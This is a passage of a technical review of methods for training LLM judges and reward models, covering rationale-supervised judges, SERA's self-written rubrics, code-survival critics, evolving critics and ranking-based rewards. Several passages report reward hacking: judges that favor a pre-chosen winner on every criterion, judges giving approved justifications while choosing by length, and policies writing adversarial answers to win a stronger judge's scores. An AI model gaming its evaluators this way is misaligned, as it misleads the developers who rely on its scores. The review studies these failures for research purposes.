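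The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini had about the same accuracy as o3 but almost half its consistency. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its goals during training. The experiments show only that models can give poor reasons for correct verdicts.

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

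$$R = \mathbb{I}(v = v^*) \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

$R_h$ is the set of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge gives three, and its first and third match. The score is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the score falls to 0.29, so the judge scores higher when it puts matching reasons first. This score gives partial credit, whereas R-Align's check passes or fails the whole rationale.

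The verdict has to stay in the formula. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

The larger of the two resulting judges, RationaleRM with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench. The same model trained on verdicts alone scored 84.9 and 75.7. Verdict-only training lowered consistency with the human reasons from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline. Consistency there was 24% before training, 17% with verdicts alone and 25% with the combined reward.

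With verdict-only training, the share of reasons in the critiques that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell almost to zero.

A policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1 in creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang, Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a judge trained on human critiques. A policy trained with that judge won 52% of its comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model graders. Neither result includes human ratings of the policies.

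*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift in a judge that writes criteria and gives a separate verdict on each. Training it only on the overall verdict raised its overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the match between its criteria and human ones fell from 30.2 to 27.4, and the accuracy of its verdicts on matching criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge trained this way can earn the full reward by picking the correct winner first and then favoring it on every criterion.

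Their remedy is a small, fixed model that sees the two answers and one criterion but not the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge awards all four of its criteria to A, while the small model gives two to A and one to B, and calls the fourth a tie. The judge then earns half the available credit for its criteria. With this reward and some guidance from reference rubrics, accuracy rose to 76.7% overall and to 65.8% for verdicts on matching criteria.

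### Does the check only move the problem?

All these methods use a second model to check the first model's judgments, which raises the question of why the second should be trusted more. The available evidence suggests that the choice of second model matters less than the reference it works from. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their matching model with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the consistency scores hardly changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reference on 49 critiques of known quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 73% of them correctly without a human critique to compare against and 92% with one. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%.

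So R-Align depends mainly on the quality of its references, and these are a weak point. For most of the training data, Gemini wrote the reference after seeing the label and had to justify that label, much as o3 did when it corrected RM-R1's training traces. If it found no material difference between the responses, it was instructed to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. If a label is wrong, or the annotator simply preferred bullet points, the judge learns to repeat a rationalization. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's checks with human ones in 53 cases and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but this tested whether Gemini could apply the HelpSteer3 references, not whether the references were right.

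Sun and colleagues also object that a valid reason can differ from the reference, and that a reason resembling the reference can rest on a false claim. Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning may support one verdict, but argue that good reasons must largely converge because strong models rarely fail the check. There is some support for this, since GPT-5 and Claude come from different developers than Gemini and also did well on HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored best on a test for which it wrote the references and did the marking. The models may also share habits that people don't, and they matched only 40% of human reasons, which hardly suggests that they have converged on human judgment.

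Human references are therefore the safer choice, but they are expensive and few data sets have them. Sun and colleagues do without references. They check whether a rationale's claims are true of the two answers, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its claims support the verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter judge picked the right HelpSteer3 answer in both presentation orders 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% for R-Align's judge of that size. It also updated its assessment in 93% of cases when the researchers edited an answer to change an important fact, up from 87% before training. But language models find the important differences and do much of the checking, so this method also depends on trusting their judgments. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reduces that dependence by planting errors in the answers, so the evaluator knows what the judge should have found.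 This works for factual mistakes, but it is less clear that it would work for faults such as a lack of sympathy.

None of these checks can establish that the judge chose an answer for the reasons it wrote, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge about their own check. A judge could learn to write the approved justification while still choosing answers by length. Supervising the reasons also doesn't make a judge safe to optimize against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges became effective only when they had access to a stronger judge's reasoning during training. The policies trained with these judges earned high scores from the stronger judge by learning to write adversarial answers.

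## Self-evaluating agents: rubrics trained against verified outcomes

R-Align checks a judge's reasons against a text that another model wrote, and that text may be wrong. On checkable tasks, a developer can instead test whether a rubric gives higher scores to the attempts that succeeded. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this test to train an agent that writes its own rubrics.

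### An agent that grades the work it hands out

The agent, called SERA, splits a task into subtasks and gives them to copies of itself, which can split them further. It is built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A program can check the result of the whole task, but the agent invents the subtasks as it goes, so they often have no test of their own. SERA therefore writes a short weighted rubric for each subtask before the copy starts work, and the rubric stays fixed from then on. When the copy has finished, the same model scores the result:

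$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

This is the usual weighted average of the marks, with weights that add up to 1, multiplied by $g$. The value of $g$ is 1 if the model judges that the copy completed the subtask and 0 if not.

Suppose an agent has to craft a ladder and asks a copy of itself to make seven sticks. The agent's rubric gives a weight of 0.8 to having seven sticks in the inventory and 0.2 to leaving enough wood for the rest of the job. The copy makes the sticks but uses half the wood it should have left, so it scores 1 on the first criterion and 0.5 on the second. Its reward is the weighted total, 0.9. The environment rewards the top-level agent based on whether the ladder exists.

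As in Rubric-ARM, the rubric writer in SERA can't fit its criteria to an answer it has already seen. But SERA uses the same weights to write the rubric, do the task and grade the result. Lyu and colleagues expected that if success on the whole task were also used to reward the rubrics, rubric writing and solving would adapt to each other, raising scores without improving the work. They therefore train rubric writing on the verified results of subtasks.

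At each handover, the training program copies the state of the game and has the agent attempt the subtask eight times. A verifier gives each attempt an outcome $y$, and the rubric gives it a score $s$. The reward for writing the rubric is

$$r^{\text{rub}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j), \qquad P = \{(i,j): y_i > y_j\}$$

where $P$ contains every pair in which attempt $i$ had a better verified outcome than attempt $j$, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the better attempt should win. The highest possible reward is 0.

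In an example with four attempts and a margin of 0.2, the two successes score 0.9 and 0.6, and the two failures score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order and at least 0.2 apart. In the fourth, the success scores 0.6 and the failure 0.7. That difference of −0.1 is 0.3 below the margin, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.3 and the reward is −0.3/4, or −0.075. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare and the program skips the subtask.

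### What the verified outcomes added

Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of writing and scoring rubrics on TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which a program can check the subtasks as well as the final item. The 632 test tasks have four levels of difficulty. In the version with trained rubrics, two of every 18 updates trained the writing of rubrics and the other 16 trained the work itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three runs for the overall figure:

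| Rubric writer | Scorer | Rubric training | All tasks | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, one rubric for all subtasks | SERA | none | 67.77 ± 1.14 | 62.01 | 2.45 |
| SERA | SERA | none | 72.26 ± 0.18 | 73.28 | 3.92 |
| Kimi | SERA | none | 71.41 ± 0.37 | 68.38 | 3.19 |
| Kimi | Kimi | none | 73.10 ± 1.11 | 77.45 | 4.17 |
| SERA | SERA | verified outcomes | 74.84 ± 1.41 | 79.90 | 11.52 |
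| SERA | SERA | verified outcomes and score spread | 65.77 ± 1.21 | 52.45 | 2.94 |

Training the rubric writer on verified outcomes added 2.58 points, or about 16 tasks, nearly all of them at the two harder levels. Based on the reported deviations, that gain has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is probably real, though three runs per version are too few to be sure. The 1.74-point lead over Kimi has a standard error of about 1.0 and could easily be noise. It is therefore safer to conclude that a trained 4-billion-parameter model provides rewards about as good as a frontier judge's, although Lyu and colleagues conclude that its rewards are better.

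Writing a new rubric for each subtask made a bigger difference than training the rubric writer. The agent that reused one general rubric had a task completion rate 4.49 points lower than the agent that wrote new rubrics without being trained to do so.

The verifier's results were also more useful for training rubrics than as rewards. The baseline, an earlier method called Recursive Agent Optimization, rewards each copy directly with the verified pass or fail. Unlike a pass or fail, a rubric score can distinguish a tidy solution from one that barely works. The baseline completed 68.93% of the tasks with about 551,000 verifier calls. The version with trained rubrics scored 5.91 points higher with about 367,000 calls, although untrained rubrics had already gained 3.33 of those points.

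Rubric training helped more on the second benchmark, TextWorld-Sync, where copies of the agent cook several dishes in a shared kitchen. Success rose from 51.10% with untrained rubrics to 60.26% with trained ones, far more than the variation between runs. But only the finished meal had a verified outcome. No program can check the invented subtasks, so a language model labeled each attempt as a success or failure. The clearest gain in the paper therefore comes from rubrics trained to match another model's labels.

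Lyu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge subtasks also makes the agent better at solving them, because both use the same weights. They test this with a variant that trains the agent to write rubrics but rewards its work only with pass or fail. This variant scored 3.54 points above the baseline on TextCraft-Synth but 6.31 below it on TextWorld-Sync, so learning to write rubrics doesn't reliably help by itself.

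These figures measure the agent's task performance, which is only indirect evidence that its criteria are good. In a more direct test on TextWorld-Sync, the agent made two attempts at each step and kept the one its rubric scored higher. With the full SERA system, which also rewards the agent for dividing tasks well, success rose from 65.07% to 67.50%. An agent without SERA's training gained nothing from choosing by its own rubrics. But the trained agent's gain is also within the noise, since its single-attempt results had a standard deviation of 3.48 points. The untrained agent, meanwhile, seldom had a good attempt to choose.

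### Why rewarding spread made the rubrics worse

Success fell from 74.84% to 65.77%, well below the result with untrained rubrics, when Lyu and colleagues added a reward for score variance to their ranking reward. The variance reward, adapted from a method called EvoRubrics, needs no verifier. It encourages rubrics to spread scores out, because tied scores give the policy no learning signal.

If the failures in the earlier example of four attempts had scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the successes 0.7 and 0.2, the variance would still be 0.065, although the rubric would now mostly score failures above successes. The ranking reward would drop from −0.075 to −0.5. A rubric can also increase the variance by giving different scores to attempts that failed equally, such as a high score to a copy that wrote a neat plan and a low score to one that didn't, when neither made any sticks.

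Lyu and colleagues add that in a tree of subtasks, spread reflects differences in the subtasks' difficulty more than the quality of the rubric. They didn't test a reward for spread alone, but the reward did harm even when combined with labels that showed which attempts had succeeded.

### Judging code by whether people keep it

SERA's results support the claim that verified outcomes can improve criteria for tasks of the same checkable kind. They don't test Moonshot's broader claim about Kimi K2, that practice on checkable tasks improves a judge of essays or advice. Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on two synthetic games with checkable goals, such as making seven sticks. They left tasks without an exactly verifiable final outcome for future work.

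Software written with a user is an intermediate case. Tests can check whether the code runs, but the user also cares whether it is easy to review and does what they wanted. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from what people did with an agent's code. One label records whether they merged the proposed change into the project. The other is code survival, the share of the agent's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged version. If an agent writes 200 lines and a reviewer replaces 50, survival is 0.75.

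Survival and merge labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues had about 152,000 pieces of work from real users of the OpenHands coding agent, each running from a request to the agent saying it had finished. Only 4% had a survival label and 6% a merge label. To learn from the rest, they drew up 24 yes-or-no features and similar ratings, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped testing or frustrated the user. OpenAI's o3 annotated every piece of work without access to the outcome. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to predict both the features and the outcome.

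The features are a fixed rubric, which domain experts refined from language models' suggestions, so this judge doesn't write its own criteria. It outputs predictions without a critique. It is close to a scalar reward model that has learned from a rubric.

The table shows the judges trained on survival. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the percentage of coding tasks solved when the judge picks one of eight attempts. It covers 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts passed the tests and others failed.

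| Training data | AUC on code survival | Best of eight on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks with unit tests | 0.45 | 45.6 |
| With real outcomes added | 0.65 | 63.6 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9 |

A judge trained only on benchmark tasks couldn't predict which code people would keep or which would be merged (AUC 0.48 for merges). Wang and colleagues infer that passing unit tests is a poor guide to success with real users. This is the closest thing to a test of K2's claim, and the transfer failed. But the judge also did worse than chance at picking attempts by their unit tests, the skill it was supposed to have learned. It may simply have been a bad judge, with only 4,238 benchmark attempts to learn from. A fair test would start with a judge that is clearly good at the checkable task.

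The features made the judge more dependable across agents. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the judge trained on outcomes alone did 8.1 points worse than random choice, while the one that also learned the features did 2.6 points better. The training target mattered just as much. The best judge was trained to count code as a success only if every line survived, and a version trained on the same data to predict the exact share of lines that survived fell back to 45.6%.

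Wang and colleagues ran a small test of the judge as a source of training data, fine-tuning a coding model on 3,673 pieces of work that the judge had rated highly. The model then solved 47.8% of 500 SWE-bench tasks, up from 46.6%, a gain of six tasks. It solved 50.4% when fine-tuned on work selected by actual survival instead.

### Evidence on transfer to open-ended tasks

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in policies. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet tuned as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts. In one run, the prompts were mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. In another, they were open-ended chat requests, and a scalar Skywork reward model scored the responses.

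| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on checked mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but it brought the policy only about halfway to the score that chat training reached. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored 30.3. Some of the rise from 4.3 may also come from an untuned model learning to give an orderly answer at all.

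Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already encode much of what makes an answer correct. The third row matters most for K2. Even with a reward model that can recognize a good conversational answer, mathematics prompts gave the policy little chance to learn to write one. If judging works the same way, a critic that practises on mathematics would need practice on open-ended answers too. But judging may work differently, since the ability to recognize a good letter may carry over from mathematics more easily than the ability to write one.

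No experiment seems to have trained a judge only on checkable tasks and then compared its verdicts on essays or advice with people's preferences, though two other projects come close. *J1* (2025) trains a judge on pairs of answers from checkable and uncheckable tasks, but mixes them from the start, so its main recipe can't show how much training on one kind helps with the other. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains models to advise agents, using outcomes on one set of questions, and tests them on web research and customer service. These tasks differ from the training questions, but the agents still have to find answers or follow a company's rules.

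### Judges that fall behind

Even a well-trained judge can go out of date, so K2's critic keeps training on new answers. Four recent methods also change the criteria or the feedback as the system improves.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, improve a model's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it) without changing its weights. After each round, the system turns recurring failures into criteria. A judge that doesn't know the outcomes marks every attempt against them, and the system favours criteria that distinguish failures from successes and cover many current failures. The top ten criteria guide changes to the harness. The system keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than a set threshold.

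On unseen tasks from five fields, the Qwen3.5 agent averaged 53.7 with evolving criteria, 45.8 with no criteria and 44.4 with the initial criteria frozen. The unmodified agent scored 44.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that outdated criteria can be worse than none, because the agent keeps directing effort at problems it has already solved.

Frozen criteria beat having none in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics, but scored 10 points lower in knowledge work and 8.1 lower in writing code, which pulled down their average. The knowledge-work scores are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so the 10-point gap is probably five tasks. Evolving criteria did best in every field, so the case for updating criteria is stronger than the case for dropping frozen ones, which rests on the average.

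*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also updates its feedback model along with the agent. That model's prompt includes the official score for the task and instructions to give one or two suggestions based strictly on the scoring, with no praise. The feedback is therefore based on a verified result, which essays don't have.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a feedback model for writing and research reports. The model comments on a draft, and the policy revises it. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then scores the exchange from 1 to 10, considering whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it and whether that aspect improved. GRPO trains the feedback model on these scores, using four comments per draft. The policy then learns through DPO to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts.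 In the co-evolving version, the feedback model and the policy alternate training for three rounds.

On WritingBench, a writing test scored by a model, the policy started at 72.33. It reached 75.41 with feedback from gpt-oss-120B itself, 75.96 with the trained feedback model, and 76.72 when the policy and feedback model evolved together. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three annotators preferred the co-evolved policy to the one trained with static feedback 36 times and preferred the latter 5 times. This preference was much clearer than the 0.76-point difference in score.

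It is less clear that the fresh feedback caused this. The co-evolved policy also wrote new drafts in each round, while the other policy trained in a single stage on drafts from the starting model. A run with three rounds of new drafts and a frozen feedback model would separate the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues don't include one in their main comparison.

Feedback worked best when it was tailored to the policy receiving it. Three feedback models with the same training, each tailored to a different policy, all improved the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The one tailored to that policy raised its score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for one tailored to a smaller Qwen3 model and 2.29 for one tailored to a small Llama. Larger feedback models also wrote comments that looked better but did not reliably lead to better revisions. A weak policy may be unable to use a comment that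 a strong one can, so feedback probably needs to change as the policy learns.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's answers in pairs and change the rubric criteria during training, arguing that policies overfit a fixed judge. In 70.5% of comparisons, people preferred the trained policy's creative writing to the base model's. The base model had none of this training, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

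## Ranking-based rewards: generative and scalar judges compared in policy training

A generative judge outputs a written grade or a verdict on a pair of responses, which the developer has to convert into a reward. Any comparison with a scalar model in policy training therefore also tests the conversion, since accurate verdicts can still produce poor rewards.

### From a written verdict to a number

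The simplest method is to have the judge write a grade for each answer, so eight answers need eight judgments. But grades are coarse. If six answers get a 7 and two get an 8, GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of −0.58, even if one of them nearly got an 8 and another nearly got a 6.

Developers can look for finer distinctions in the judge's token probabilities. Before a judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible word, and a probability of 0.8 for "A" seems to carry more information than the letter alone. In a common version, the policy writes one reference answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares every other answer with it. The reward for answer $o$ to prompt $x$ is

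$$r(x, o) = \pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, o, o_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the judge, $o_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and "A" is the verdict that $o$ is better.

This works badly if the judge reasons before it decides. Once it has written that the first answer is more accurate and better organized, its verdict is almost settled, and the probability is close to 0 or 1. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a judge of single answers on the HelpSteer3 preferences and found that 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain. If four answers all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.995, 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability also measures how sure the judge is, not how much better the answer is, so it can be close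 to 1 even when the only improvement is one corrected typo.

The third option is to use only the verdicts on every pair of answers, which takes 28 comparisons for 8 answers and 120 for 16. The verdicts can also contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. RRM makes fewer comparisons by running a knockout tournament, and Rubric-ARM does so by comparing each answer with a single reference. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on single references did not measure how much this shortcut lowers quality.

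The proposed solution is a judge that grades answers one at a time but learns from ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the judge critiques and scores each answer several times. Each attempt earns a reward based on how well its score separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6, 6, 5 and 4. In one version of the method, the attempt that scored the preferred answer 8 earns a reward of 1, because 8 is higher than all four rejected scores. The attempt that scored it 5 earns 0.25, because 5 is higher than only one of them. The judge thus learns a scale that it can apply to any single answer, without training on answers that people have scored.

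Eight answers then need only eight judgments in policy training. Song and colleagues claim that policies trained this way do better than those trained with pairwise judges, with much less computation, though in their list of contributions they call the results only "competitive". On fixed test sets, their judge nearly matches the leading pairwise judges. Neither comparison is with scalar models, which also need only eight scores.

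### Building the reward from a ranking

Wang and colleagues argue that generative judges are good at comparing answers but bad at scoring them, so the reward should come from comparisons alone. Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), has two versions.

In the first, called self-competitive ranking, the answers to a prompt compete with each other. Suppose the policy writes four toasts for a retiring colleague, A to D. The judge compares each of the six pairs eight times, and the majority decides:

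| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 8–0 | A |
| A and B | 7–1 | A |
| B and D | 7–1 | B |
| B and C | 6–2 | B |
| C and D | 6–2 | C |
| A and C | 3–5 | C |

A, B and C have two wins each because they beat each other in a circle, so a plain count of wins would tie them. RRC instead looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, a principle known as the Kemeny rule. Finding that order exactly becomes slow with many answers, so the program approximates it by accepting the most lopsided results first and discarding any later result that would close a circle. Here it accepts A over D, A over B, B over D and B over C, which together imply A over C, so it drops the 5–3 result for C over A. The final order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 11 of the 48 votes, fewer than any other order.

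Each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it. The four toasts receive rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which GRPO converts into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Repairing circular preferences helps somewhat. Without this step, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score was 0.6 points lower with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

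Wang and colleagues want better answers to earn higher rewards, and the gaps between rewards to be proportional to the gaps in quality. Proportionality matters because GRPO cancels only the rewards' offset and scale. If the gaps are proportional, the policy learns exactly as if it were rewarded with the true quality scores, but uneven distortions of the gaps carry over into the advantages.

Self-competitive ranking doesn't meet the second condition, though they say it meets both. A strict order of four answers always produces the same four rewards. If the toasts deserved 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 3, the correct advantages would be 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73. The ranking gives C, the toast that deserved 8.8, −0.45 instead of 0.54, so the policy becomes less likely to write a toast almost as good as the best one.

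The second version, anchor-guided ranking, handles this case better. Before training starts, a frozen copy of the policy writes a set of anchor answers. The judge compares each new answer with every anchor, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats. If A beats all of five anchors, B and C beat four, and D beats none, the advantages are 0.91, 0.39, 0.39 and −1.69. The gap between two answers now reflects how many anchors lie between them, and C gets a positive advantage for a good toast.

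Wang and colleagues present the anchors as a way to save comparisons, but they do so only when there are few anchors. Comparing four answers with five anchors takes 20 comparisons, while comparing the answers with each other takes six. With eight answers, anchors save comparisons only if there are three or fewer. The main experiments used eight anchors, which makes 64 comparisons per prompt instead of 28.

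They freeze the anchors because they expect that a standard that rose as the policy improved would make training less stable. But if the policy came to beat every anchor on a prompt, all its answers would tie and it would learn nothing more from that prompt.

### A comparison on equal preferences

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative judges from the same 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using the same 40,500 preferences from HelpSteer3. On fixed pairs of answers, the 3-billion-parameter generative judge was clearly more accurate than its scalar counterpart. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples and used each judge to train it by GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 scores are win rates against GPT-4. On WildBench, which uses prompts from real users, a language model grades each answer.

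The table shows the results for a policy that reasons in writing before it answers. The judges saw only the final answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B judge | Arena-Hard v2, 3B | WildBench, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B judge | Arena-Hard v2, 8B | WildBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
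| Verdict probability, judge reasons first | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 7.2 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| RRC, answers ranked against each other | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| RRC, anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| RRC, anchors and eight votes | 37.5 | 10.2 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

The generative judge that reasons was only slightly better than the scalar model when probabilities served as rewards, but clearly better when rewards came from rankings. With probabilities, it led by 0.9 and 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by less than a point on Arena-Hard v2. On WildBench, it was 1.5 points ahead at the smaller size and 1.5 behind at the larger. With rankings, it led by at least 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly 7 on WildBench. The pattern was the same when the policy did not write out its reasoning.

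The gains on Arena-Hard v2 are less certain. The test has 500 prompts, so a rise from 7.4 to 9.0 amounts to eight prompts, and the scores have no error margins.

Language models grade all three tests, so higher scores could partly reflect better formatting. Mathematics offers a useful check because formatting doesn't make an answer correct. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy solved 42.0% of MATH-500 problems after training with the scalar model, 41.2% with verdict probabilities and 47.8% with anchors.

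Extra judgments explain only part of the gain. Using the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as RRC. Majority voting raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4 to 32.8, still well below the 36.4 and 35.8 of the two RRC versions. Averaging the probabilities instead lowered it to 30.1. The variety of comparison answers may matter, since judging an answer against the same reference eight times adds little information, while judging it against eight different answers shows where it ranks among them. In mathematics, however, voting brought the probability method to 45.2, close to RRC's 45.6 and 46.4.

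The experiment also doesn't test ranking-based rewards with a scalar model, which would have been easy to do. Wang and colleagues could have sorted the eight scalar scores, or scored the anchors once and counted how many each answer beat. They left the scalar model out of the test with equal numbers of judgments because asking it repeatedly adds nothing, but its scores can still be ranked. Ranking might not help a scalar model, since its scores already contain some information about the size of the gaps between answers. Without this comparison, though, we can't tell how much of RRC's lead over the scalar model comes from the generative judge and how much from the ranking. Wang and colleagues also didn't report results for RRC with a judge that gives verdicts without reasoning.

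Both judges learned from the same preference labels, but the generative judge also learned from the explanations people wrote for their choices. Generative judges have the advantage of being able to use such text, but the lead may come from the richer data as much as from judging in writing.

The scalar model raised the Llama policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.1 points, but raised the score of a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by only 0.7. The generative judge with anchors raised them by 8.4 and 7.4 points, respectively. All the judges in that comparison were 3-billion-parameter Llama models, so the mismatch of base models that Malik and colleagues described may harm a generative judge's results less than a scalar one's, although two policies are too few to establish this.

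The constant of 0.1 sets how much quality counts relative to formatting, because a policy that reasons in writing also earns 1 point for the correct format. Without that format reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel the constant. At 0.1, the best of eight answers earns at most 0.7 points from the ranking. Performance held steady for constants between 0.05 and 0.5 and fell gradually above 1. The shrinking relative weight of the format reward is a simpler explanation for this decline than the unstable normalization that Wang and colleagues blame.

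### A stronger scalar model, and a task with known answers

The scalar models in *RRC* learned from 40,500 preferences, a tiny fraction of what the best scalar models use. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used one of these, Skywork-Reward-V2. Their generative judge was GPT-4o-mini, which checked answers against a rubric for each prompt. Both judges trained the same policies with GRPO on 10,000 prompts. The table averages five tests of chat and instruction following, and four of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code:

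| Policy | Open-ended, scalar | Open-ended, generative | Other tasks, scalar | Other tasks, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 28.8 | 28.3 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.3 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 68.7 |

The scalar model did better in all six comparisons, usually by less than a point. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions, both Qwen policies scored higher with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (35.4 vs. 32.8 and 43.9 vs. 43.2), but the Llama policy scored slightly lower. GPT-4o-mini's rubrics may have helped the smaller policy follow the prompt.

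This is a comparison of two particular judges more than of two kinds of judge. Skywork, the scalar judge, had been trained extensively on preferences, while GPT-4o-mini was a small general model not trained to judge. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers against a checklist, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with RRC's rankings. The policy trained with Skywork kept writing longer answers, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to Skywork rewarding length over quality.

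Fine-tuning the same policies to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100,000 prompts gave higher open-ended averages than training with either judge, at 30.5, 38.5 and 44.8. The reward that Jiang and colleagues propose uses no judge during training and did better still, at 31.1, 39.8 and 46.3. Before training, a language model picks out the key terms in good reference answers and writes short programs that check length and formatting. The reward then depends on how well an answer reproduces the sequence of key terms and passes the checks. This method requires good reference answers.

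*SHE* (Jiao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of judge on a task from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, which needs to decide how relevant a product is to a search such as "non-turtleneck sweater". The policy interprets the query and the product, checks the category and the attributes, and then assigns a relevance grade. People have labeled the correct grades, but the two interpretations have no single correct wording, so in the full system a 13-billion-parameter generative judge scores them.

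In a comparison on about 13,000 examples, ordinary GRPO reached a macro F1 of 77.04 (the F1 score averaged over the relevance grades). Adding a scalar reward model raised it by 0.27 points, and adding a generative one instead raised it by 0.62. The 0.35-point gap is small, since an accuracy of 77% on 13,000 examples has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points and macro F1 is unlikely to be more precise. Testing both policies on the same examples does make the gap somewhat more reliable. Jiao and colleagues don't describe the scalar model's size or training data, so the comparison may not be fair. The final grade is also checkable, which makes the task a poor stand-in for essays or advice. Jiao and colleagues add that engineers can read why the generative judge gave a low score and look for the fault, which they consider another advantage.

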